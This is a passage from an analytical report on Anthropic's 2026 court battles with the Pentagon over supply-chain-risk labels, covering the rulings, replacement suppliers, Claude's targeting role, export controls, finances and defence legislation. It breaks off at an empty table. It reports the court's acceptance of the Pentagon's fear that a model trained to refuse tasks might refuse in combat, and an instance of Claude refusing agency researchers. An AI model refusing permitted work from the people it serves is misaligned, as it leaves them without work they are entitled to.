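FASCSA, the 2018 statute, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and civilian agencies can use it too. But an agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response before deciding, although a faster process is available in urgent national security cases. A supplier can challenge an exclusion by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

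Anthropic therefore challenged the FASCSA order in Washington and filed its other challenges in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case. Those challenges were to the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all federal agencies, and Hegseth's post telling military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

### The California case

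On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three measures while the case continued. It restored the situation as it was on 27 February before Trump's post. The Pentagon could still drop Claude and switch suppliers if it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed a week later but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

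Lin issued her 59-page final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides didn't dispute the facts that mattered.

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and refused to change them. Michael had argued in his memo that the terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, but Lin saw no relation between a contract position and sabotage.

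The government's better argument was that a supplier hostile enough to fight in the press might later turn to sabotage, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's prediction. Lin answered that even under the most deferential review, the Pentagon must be able to give some reason to suspect sabotage. Without that requirement, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

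She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth sent identical notices to six congressional committees without discussing any less intrusive measure in them.

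The timing made her doubt the official reasons altogether. Michael wrote his memo on the first business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 17 March he swore in a declaration that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk of model updates.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic and said he couldn't have meant it literally. But Hegseth never withdrew the post announcing the ban, and law firms were already advising clients that defence contractors might want to reconsider their dealings with the company.

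#### Free speech

To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei was publicly discussing how far the government should use AI for war and surveillance. As evidence of the government's motive, she cited Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's growing hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

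The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the trouble started only when it refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, because the two limits had also been in place for years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was public. Michael also kept negotiating after the designation, which suggested to her that the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's position in private and was punishing the company for stating it publicly.

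Lin had strong evidence that Anthropic's speech was one of the reasons for the punishment, since Michael had written it down. The evidence that Anthropic would not have been punished without that speech is weaker. Lin stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had already set his deadline for that day and tied the threat to the contract term. A supplier that refused the same term quietly would have made a good comparison, but neither court had one. This gap hurt Anthropic's case less than it might have, because the government had the burden of proof by that stage.

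#### Due process and the injunction

The Fifth Amendment protects a company against harm to its reputation only if the company also loses something it had a legal right to, which in this case was the right to compete for government work. The government must then usually notify the company and hear its side before acting, unless the matter is urgent.

Lin found no urgency, because the Pentagon tests every new Claude model and decides when to install it. She thought a hearing might have mattered, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to models it had already delivered. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The government had listed Hesai, a technology company, as a "Chinese military company", and the judges held that Hesai should have had notice and a chance to respond before being listed.

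Anthropic lost one of its five claims, that Trump had no authority to issue his order, because it had barely argued the point.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside. She also granted a permanent injunction, because setting them aside wouldn't stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order or from retaliating again. Under the injunction, the Pentagon and other agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

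### The Washington case

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the beginning. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA order while they heard the case. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they sided with the military after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. They agreed, however, to decide the case quickly.

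The two preliminary rulings left Anthropic protected from April against Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation still kept it out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar said the Pentagon could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon in April to withdraw the designation. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its right to challenge that decision too. The court joined the two petitions, so the ruling has two case numbers, 26-1049 and 26-1162.

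#### The majority's reasoning

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him.

The majority began with the words "any person" and read FASCSA to mean that a supplier can pose a risk without being an enemy or wishing anyone harm. The statute covers people who sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the majority wrote, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

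This let the government avoid the problem that had most weakened its case in California, which was that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. The majority held that Anthropic's training of the model before delivery could by itself constrain military operations, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. A model trained to refuse some tasks may refuse a soldier's request even if Anthropic never changes it after delivery.

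The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, not whether it was right, and resolved unclear wording in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate in combat.

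The first piece of evidence is weak. If it refers to the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that incident didn't involve the version of Claude that the Pentagon used. But a model can fail at a critical moment even if its maker means no harm, and the Pentagon only had to show that its worry was reasonable.

The Pentagon hadn't followed FASCSA's procedure for advance notice either. The majority called this harmless because it concluded that hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. The Pentagon's refusal to reconsider in June somewhat supports that conclusion, although an agency defending a decision in court has obvious reasons not to reverse it. Unfortunately, the majority's reasoning also makes it easier to call a hearing pointless when an official is more determined to exclude a supplier.

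On due process, the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then a fair chance to contest them. They also accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but they saw no connection between the two. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential.

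#### Henderson's dissent

According to Steptoe, Judge Henderson thought that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as Section 3252. No judge on the panel found that Anthropic had such intent, so she would have ruled the designation unlawful.

The wording could support either reading. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and judges generally assume that a change in wording changes the meaning. But "any person" only establishes who can pose a risk, not what that person has to do. The statute's list begins with sabotage, and courts often use the specific items in a list to interpret a vague phrase at the end, which suggests that the phrase also requires malice. However, someone can extract data from a system without wanting to damage it, so not everything on the list clearly involves malice.

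Henderson's reading is more persuasive when one considers the consequences. Every software company arranges or controls what its product does. If that counts as manipulation, the definition excludes almost nobody, and a supplier's main remaining protection is the requirement that the secretary be reasonable.

### Where the rulings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two courts comes from differences between the statutes they applied. The D.C. Circuit accepted for its own purposes that Section 3252, the older law, requires a bad motive and that Anthropic didn't have one. It didn't say that Lin had misread that law. A supplier that falls outside the definition in Section 3252 can still meet the one in the statute the D.C. Circuit applied.

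| Question | California | Washington | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might secretly sabotage a system | Any person whose control of a product might disrupt its use | Different statutes |
| Was the Pentagon's fear justified? | No articulable reason to suspect sabotage | Reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse | Mostly different statutes |
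| Had the Pentagon shown that milder measures wouldn't work? | No | Yes | Conflict over the evidence |
| Were the procedural errors harmless? | No, a fuller process might have changed the decision | Yes, it would have made no difference | Different procedures, but a conflict over Hegseth's likely response |
| Did Anthropic have a constitutional right to be heard first? | Yes | A chance to respond afterwards was enough | Conflict |
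| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Direct conflict |

The last row is the hardest to explain. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's post, but their much angrier language does not easily explain it, because Lin found that the formal Section 3252 designation was retaliation too. Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the FASCSA order and for the same reasons, so it is difficult to see how he could have had a retaliatory motive for one and not the other.

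Michael's memo partly supports both courts. It lists Anthropic's contract terms first, then its behaviour in the press. Lin treated the publicity as the main reason the risk level had risen, while the D.C. Circuit treated the refused contract term as the cause and the publicity as incidental. The memo alone doesn't show what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused without publicity.

The D.C. Circuit's own rulings also conflict on due process. In August its judges held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the government labelled it, but in September they held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough for Anthropic, an American company. The two labels rest on different statutes, and the judges in *Hesai* left the label in place while the government corrected the procedure, so following that case would not necessarily have removed Anthropic's label. The conflict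 still looks like Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing, because an appeals court is supposed to keep its own decisions consistent.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. It said the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

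"Virtually unchecked" is a bit strong, since judges can still overturn an unreasonable designation and FASCSA covers only procurement. But it is hard to imagine a designation that judges would overturn under the majority's approach, because AI companies routinely train models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon will usually be able to describe a situation in which a refusal would be dangerous.

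In its opposition, filed on 18 November, the government said that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the circuit to settle, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the panel's own description of the questions in April, although a question can be new and difficult without affecting many people. These questions do seem to affect many people, because the majority's definition would cover most companies that sell software to the Pentagon.

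Nearly all the outside groups that filed briefs supported Anthropic. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 friend-of-the-court briefs for the company in April and one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and four technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, but no frontier lab filed one in its own name.

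This support didn't win the case. Such briefs can tell judges how a ruling would affect other people, but the majority had decided to defer to the Pentagon on national security, and a long list of signatures was no reason to stop. The brief from the former service heads could have carried more weight than the others because its signatories had run the organisations that the Pentagon said it was protecting. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported that some of the same supporters, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, asked for a rehearing in October.

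By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Those cases show that the judges are willing to reverse such rulings, but estimating the odds would also require knowing how many similar requests the court turned down. A rehearing wouldn't by itself lift the designation.

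No further action had followed the permanent injunction in California when the National Law Review described the split between the two courts. If the government appeals and the appeals court for the western states agrees with Lin, two appeals courts will have given opposite accounts of the same events. The Supreme Court would then be more likely to take up the dispute.

### What another company can expect

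Neither court questioned a company's right to refuse a contract term, or the Pentagon's right to respond by buying from another supplier. They disagreed about what else the government may do to the company.

Suppliers are most clearly protected against a secondary boycott, in which the government tells contractors to cut all commercial ties with a supplier. The government has conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order one. Lin noted that a future secretary could still apply the same pressure quietly, by declining to hire contractors who work with a disfavored company. A supplier would have trouble proving this.

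Public criticism has weaker protection. Lin's ruling helps a company that the government bans from all federal work for speaking out, but other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision. Her reasoning also depends partly on how extreme the measures were. She thought that a ban across the whole government, backed by a boycott, went far beyond a customer's decision and was meant to make a public example of Anthropic. When the government only ends a contract or declines to award one, courts weigh the supplier's right to speak against the government's needs as a customer, so the supplier would have a harder case.

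Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no, and Lin said the law had already settled the question against the government.

A company that refuses a contract term is most exposed under FASCSA. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can count as manipulation if they might deny the government a function it wants. The secretary doesn't need evidence of bad intent, and an error over advance notice may not matter. The Pentagon will probably prefer FASCSA to Section 3252, because its requirements are easier to meet and challenges go to the court that has just ruled in the Pentagon's favour.

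Companies that accepted the "all lawful uses" clause aren't clearly safe from blacklisting either. OpenAI's control over its own filters fits the phrase "arrange, operate, or control" at least as well as anything Anthropic did. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon currently trusts it, but that could change with new leadership at either organization.

A company can reduce the risk by not selling to the military, because the Pentagon would then have little to exclude. But the company would give up whatever influence a supplier has, and a general-purpose model can still reach the military inside another contractor's product.

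The FASCSA label applies only to work done under a Pentagon contract that carries the restriction. According to Mondaq, contractors can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work or in their own back offices, and they don't have to remove Anthropic products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do before the exclusion can apply broadly. The Pentagon has suggested that contractors can't use Claude on certain systems even outside contract work, which Steptoe thinks may exceed the Pentagon's authority.

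Contractors are likely to be more cautious than the law requires. They have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before they promise not to use an excluded product on a contract, which can mean checking every subcontractor. The National Law Review advises them to treat the order as an active requirement. For a firm that uses Claude only occasionally, it may be cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to document where it is and isn't used. Anthropic can therefore lose business because of the label, even where no court has said the government may take that business away.

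Court challenges can also be slow. Lin blocked the first set of measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the FASCSA designation was still in force more than eight months after it took effect, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and wait, because it had billions of dollars in revenue from other customers. A start-up that depended on defence contracts might run out of money before any judge considered the merits, so the threat of a designation could be enough to make it sign.

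## How rivals, customers and Congress responded

The courts could decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic lawfully, but they couldn't make anyone else adopt its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other suppliers could demand the same limits or take the work without them.

### The suppliers that took over

The Pentagon quickly found alternatives to Claude. By 1 May 2026, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an overview for Congress. Nvidia was among the new suppliers, according to Jain's *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (2026). OpenAI already had a deal.

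The new suppliers probably accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, because Hegseth's January strategy required it in every Pentagon AI contract by early July. Some may have negotiated extra limits, as OpenAI did. But any limits kept private would do little for other companies, because they couldn't cite them in their own negotiations.

The May agreements fit the deterrence model, but most of them might have happened anyway. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons more than a year earlier, and both Google and xAI had held Pentagon agreements since July 2025. A company that had planned to insist on limits and gave up after 27 February would be better evidence of deterrence, but it would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

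In 2018, Google's management gave in to staff protests over Project Maven. In 2026, some staff at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but Google still signed with the Pentagon. Giving in would probably have cost Google more than in 2018, because the Maven contract was tiny and Google would now have been leaving a growing market to OpenAI and xAI. At OpenAI, staff criticism may have contributed to the new wording on purchased data, but management kept the contract.

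### How long the Pentagon kept using Claude

Trump's order gave the Pentagon until the end of August to remove Claude. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military went on using Claude to help identify potential targets, Fortune reported in March. That month Michael said the Pentagon would make exceptions to the deadline where removing Claude would endanger a sensitive operation, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Axios also reported that the Pentagon was still keeping to Anthropic's terms of use. If so, the Pentagon continued to observe the two red lines after the break for as long as it needed Claude, although Anthropic had no way to check.

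Claude was hard to remove because Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System. Analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Sankar was describing his own company's product, so he may have overstated the time saved.

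None of this necessarily broke Anthropic's rules, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to help a person choose targets. Planning 1,000 strikes in four hours gives that person about 14 seconds for each. Others may review the plan afterwards, but a ban on full autonomy still allows very fast targeting on a large scale.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school near an Iranian military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Some speculated that Claude was involved. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, put much more blame on Maven and the officials behind it than on Claude, because Maven relied on old information that placed the school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Clubic, Amodei said in June that he didn't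 know whether Claude had played a part.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements by June. Michael said in Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by 10 September. A spokesperson later said that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The BBC's sources said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, so it missed its own deadline.

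This sequence fits the supplier-and-buyer model well. Switching costs delayed the Pentagon's departure by about eight months but didn't prevent it. Sankar said the change hadn't disrupted operations, though Palantir has an interest in telling customers that it can swap models easily. If he's right, Claude's advantage over its rivals mattered little to the Pentagon by the time the Pentagon left.

The long delay also makes it harder to believe that officials seriously feared sabotage. They may still have been sincere, because removing a working system during a war is dangerous too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools are difficult to remove once they are part of a larger system.

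Jain reported that Michael concluded it was irresponsible to rely on a single AI supplier. According to Sankar, the Pentagon now also uses open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. These models' parameters are public, so a customer can run and alter them without the developer's help. A licence might still forbid some uses, but the developer can't withdraw the model. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have changed how the Pentagon buys AI in a way that makes future refusals less effective.

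According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic had defended in negotiations and in court. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, Michael said it wasn't using it for "war activities", supply-chain work or anything Anthropic refused to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses and is narrower than the spokesperson's statement.

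### Mythos and the export controls

On 7 April, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to about 50 partners so they could fix their own systems. Within two weeks, the Treasury, which had dropped Claude after Trump's order, was reportedly seeking access to Mythos. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly already using it.

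Lin's injunction had blocked Trump's order in March, so the Treasury wasn't defying him. The NSA's use is harder to explain, because the FASCSA designation was still in force. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker.

Mythos gave Anthropic the kind of bargaining power the supplier-and-buyer model describes, because agencies wanted something they apparently couldn't get elsewhere. Mythos brought the company meetings and government users, but the Pentagon didn't withdraw the designation or accept the red lines. An agency could use Mythos to find security flaws in its own software without taking any position on autonomous weapons.

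Mythos also led to government restrictions on Anthropic. On 9 June, the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic turned both off for every customer, including Americans. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

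The government cited national security, and the order seems unlikely to have been further retaliation over the Pentagon dispute. Commerce restricted only two new Claude models, both with strong cyber capabilities, and withdrew the order after 18 days, whereas the Pentagon defended its designation for months. On 2 June, Trump had also signed an executive order setting up voluntary government evaluations of frontier models, so officials were already paying attention to new releases. The dispute may still have made them quicker to act against Anthropic than against a company they trusted. Testing this would require knowing how Commerce treated a rival's model with similar abilities.

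Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed to the controls. The company had kept the first Mythos from the public because of what the model could do, which gave officials good reason to worry about the next version. If those warnings helped cause the order, Anthropic influenced policy by sharing information, but the result was a restriction it probably didn't want.

The White House later became friendlier to Anthropic. TVN24 reported that Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

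### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The public's first reaction favoured Anthropic. Claude's app reached the top of the App Store on 28 February, while some users uninstalled ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal. But the ranking measures new downloads, so it doesn't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

Defence contractors were more cautious. Harris and Cho report that some stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement, while others waited to see how the conflict would end. Palantir, which had the most to lose from removing Claude quickly, said in March that it was still using the model, according to Quartz.

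Direct sales to the government hardly mattered. Apart from the Pentagon agreement, Harris and Cho found only one federal award to Anthropic, worth $18,960, from the State Department. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers but restored it after the March injunction.

Hegseth's threat of a wider boycott had little visible effect on the largest contractors. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Between May and October, it also signed computing deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX had just made its own AI deal with the Pentagon. But Lin had already blocked the boycott by then, and these contractors were selling to Anthropic,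 so they had much more to gain from defying the Pentagon than a contractor that buys Anthropic's software would.

Anthropic's revenue rose quickly throughout the dispute. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, up 45% from the second, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so sales more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

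This doesn't show that the refusal cost Anthropic nothing, because the company might have grown even faster if it had signed. If the dispute cost it a tenth of the sales it would otherwise have made between April and September, it would have taken in about $31.6 billion without the dispute, rather than about $28.4 billion. That $3.2 billion loss would be in line with the "multiple billions" that the company had warned the court about, and its revenue would still have risen sharply.

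The true cost could also be much lower, or even negative, if publicity brought in more customers than the designation drove away. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to competition from OpenAI and complaints about Anthropic's recent models, including how Fable retains customers' data. A better estimate would come from comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no work for the Pentagon.

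Most of Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is an accounting effect, so the loss isn't evidence of damage either. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the value of the notes it owed rose with its own value. According to thezvi, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Anthropic (2026) filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and published its prospectus on 26 October. In the prospectus, the company warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This is weak evidence that customers were leaving, because companies that go public commonly list a wide range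 of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. On 19 November, their first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. By the next morning, when Michael gave his CNBC interview, they had dropped to about $88 in premarket trading. His remarks can't explain most of the decline, which happened on the first day. The wider market was also volatile, and NPR's *Economist discusses Anthropic's Wall Street debut* (2026) treated the listing itself as a likely trigger.

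Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion, so they didn't expect the dispute to ruin it. But even a 1% reduction would be almost $20 billion, about 100 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement, and nobody could detect a 1% effect in a share price that moved by more than 10% in a day.

### Congress and the defence bill

On 26 February, the day Amodei refused, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, called for Congress to step in. He argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but that its threats would turn an ordinary procurement disagreement into coercion. Amodei also wanted Congress to set limits on surveillance.

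The best opportunity was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June, included rules on military AI. These largely follow a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, and its Republican majority accepted the result.

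| Subject | Earlier source | Senate committee's draft | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility for lethal force | A 2023 Pentagon directive | "Appropriate" human judgment, with commanders able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | Similar aim, but it wanted a firmer limit |
| Autonomous weapons | The same directive's review process | Allowed if people can supervise and stop them, with realistic testing and records of how they select targets | No fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable |
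| Nuclear weapons | A bipartisan proposal from 2023 | No use of AI to decide on a launch or detonation | Not one of its red lines |
| Domestic surveillance | Several Democratic proposals in 2026 | Less specific protections than those proposals | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal |

The weapons rules partly address Amodei's concern about reliability by requiring tests against opponents who adapt and a database of failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It would add work for the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

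O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That claim seems too strong, because the draft keeps the directive's vague word "appropriate". The draft does require ways for an operator to intervene, but an attack might still not need the operator's approval.

Senators had reasons unrelated to Anthropic for writing these rules. The Pentagon wanted to increase the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. At a hearing on 19 May, the Republican senator Joni Ernst told Michael that this growth was outpacing the 2023 directive, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Michael agreed that the directive needed updating, partly because of lessons from Iran.

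In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly. Coons and Reed introduced their bill three days later. They had probably started drafting it earlier, but the memorandum gave them an urgent reason to put the existing policy into law so the Pentagon couldn't loosen it alone. A looser directive could also weaken OpenAI's contract, which requires human control only where the law or Pentagon policy requires it.

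Congress was already regulating military AI before the dispute became public. The previous year's NDAA required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering threats such as tampering and corrupted training data, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). If Anthropic had signed in February, senators would still have had the Iran war, the enormous budget request and Trump's memorandum to respond to, and would probably have written something similar about weapons.

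Surveillance is a better test of Anthropic's influence, because Amodei's argument about purchased data was the most distinctive part of his case. On this issue, the committee chose weaker wording than other Democratic proposals offered. The dispute may have helped put surveillance on the agenda by encouraging senators to make those proposals, but it doesn't seem to have changed the committee's text much in Anthropic's favour.

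The rules were also far from becoming law. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the Iran war. By 15 October, the House had passed its own version, but the Senate had not gone beyond the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published a week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and negotiators can drop a provision that appears in only one version.

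Neither the weapons rules nor the surveillance rules would stop the Pentagon from blacklisting another supplier. Congress could do that by amending FASCSA to require evidence of malicious intent, which would reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists supply-chain-risk frameworks and bans on certain sources among the reforms lawmakers were advancing in the defence bills. But such measures can expand the Pentagon's power to exclude companies as easily as limit it, so their inclusion isn't evidence that Congress had taken Anthropic's side.

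## Bills that AI companies supported or opposed

Unlike the defence bill, which would govern one customer's use of AI, civilian bills regulate the labs themselves. The labs have put some of their requests about these bills in writing, and the best-documented case is California's SB 1047 of 2024. Anthropic listed the changes it wanted in a letter, and the bill's author amended the text about three weeks later, so each request can be checked against the amended bill.

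### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by very large AI models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, build a way to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen these developers. In June 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amending the bill to require outside audits from 2028.

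Anthropic (2024) wrote on 23 July that it didn't support the bill but would if the legislature made every change on its list. It objected mainly to the state suing companies over inadequate precautions before anyone had been hurt. Nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and Anthropic said that applying its own safety policy to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. It proposed letting each developer decide what to put in its safety protocol. The state would punish a developer that lied about its protocol, and the developer would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

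The liability proposal would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits too. Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. A laptop's maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but a lab can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought labs should have a duty to try.

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

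| Anthropic's request in July | SB 1047 as passed in August | Met? |
|---|---|---|
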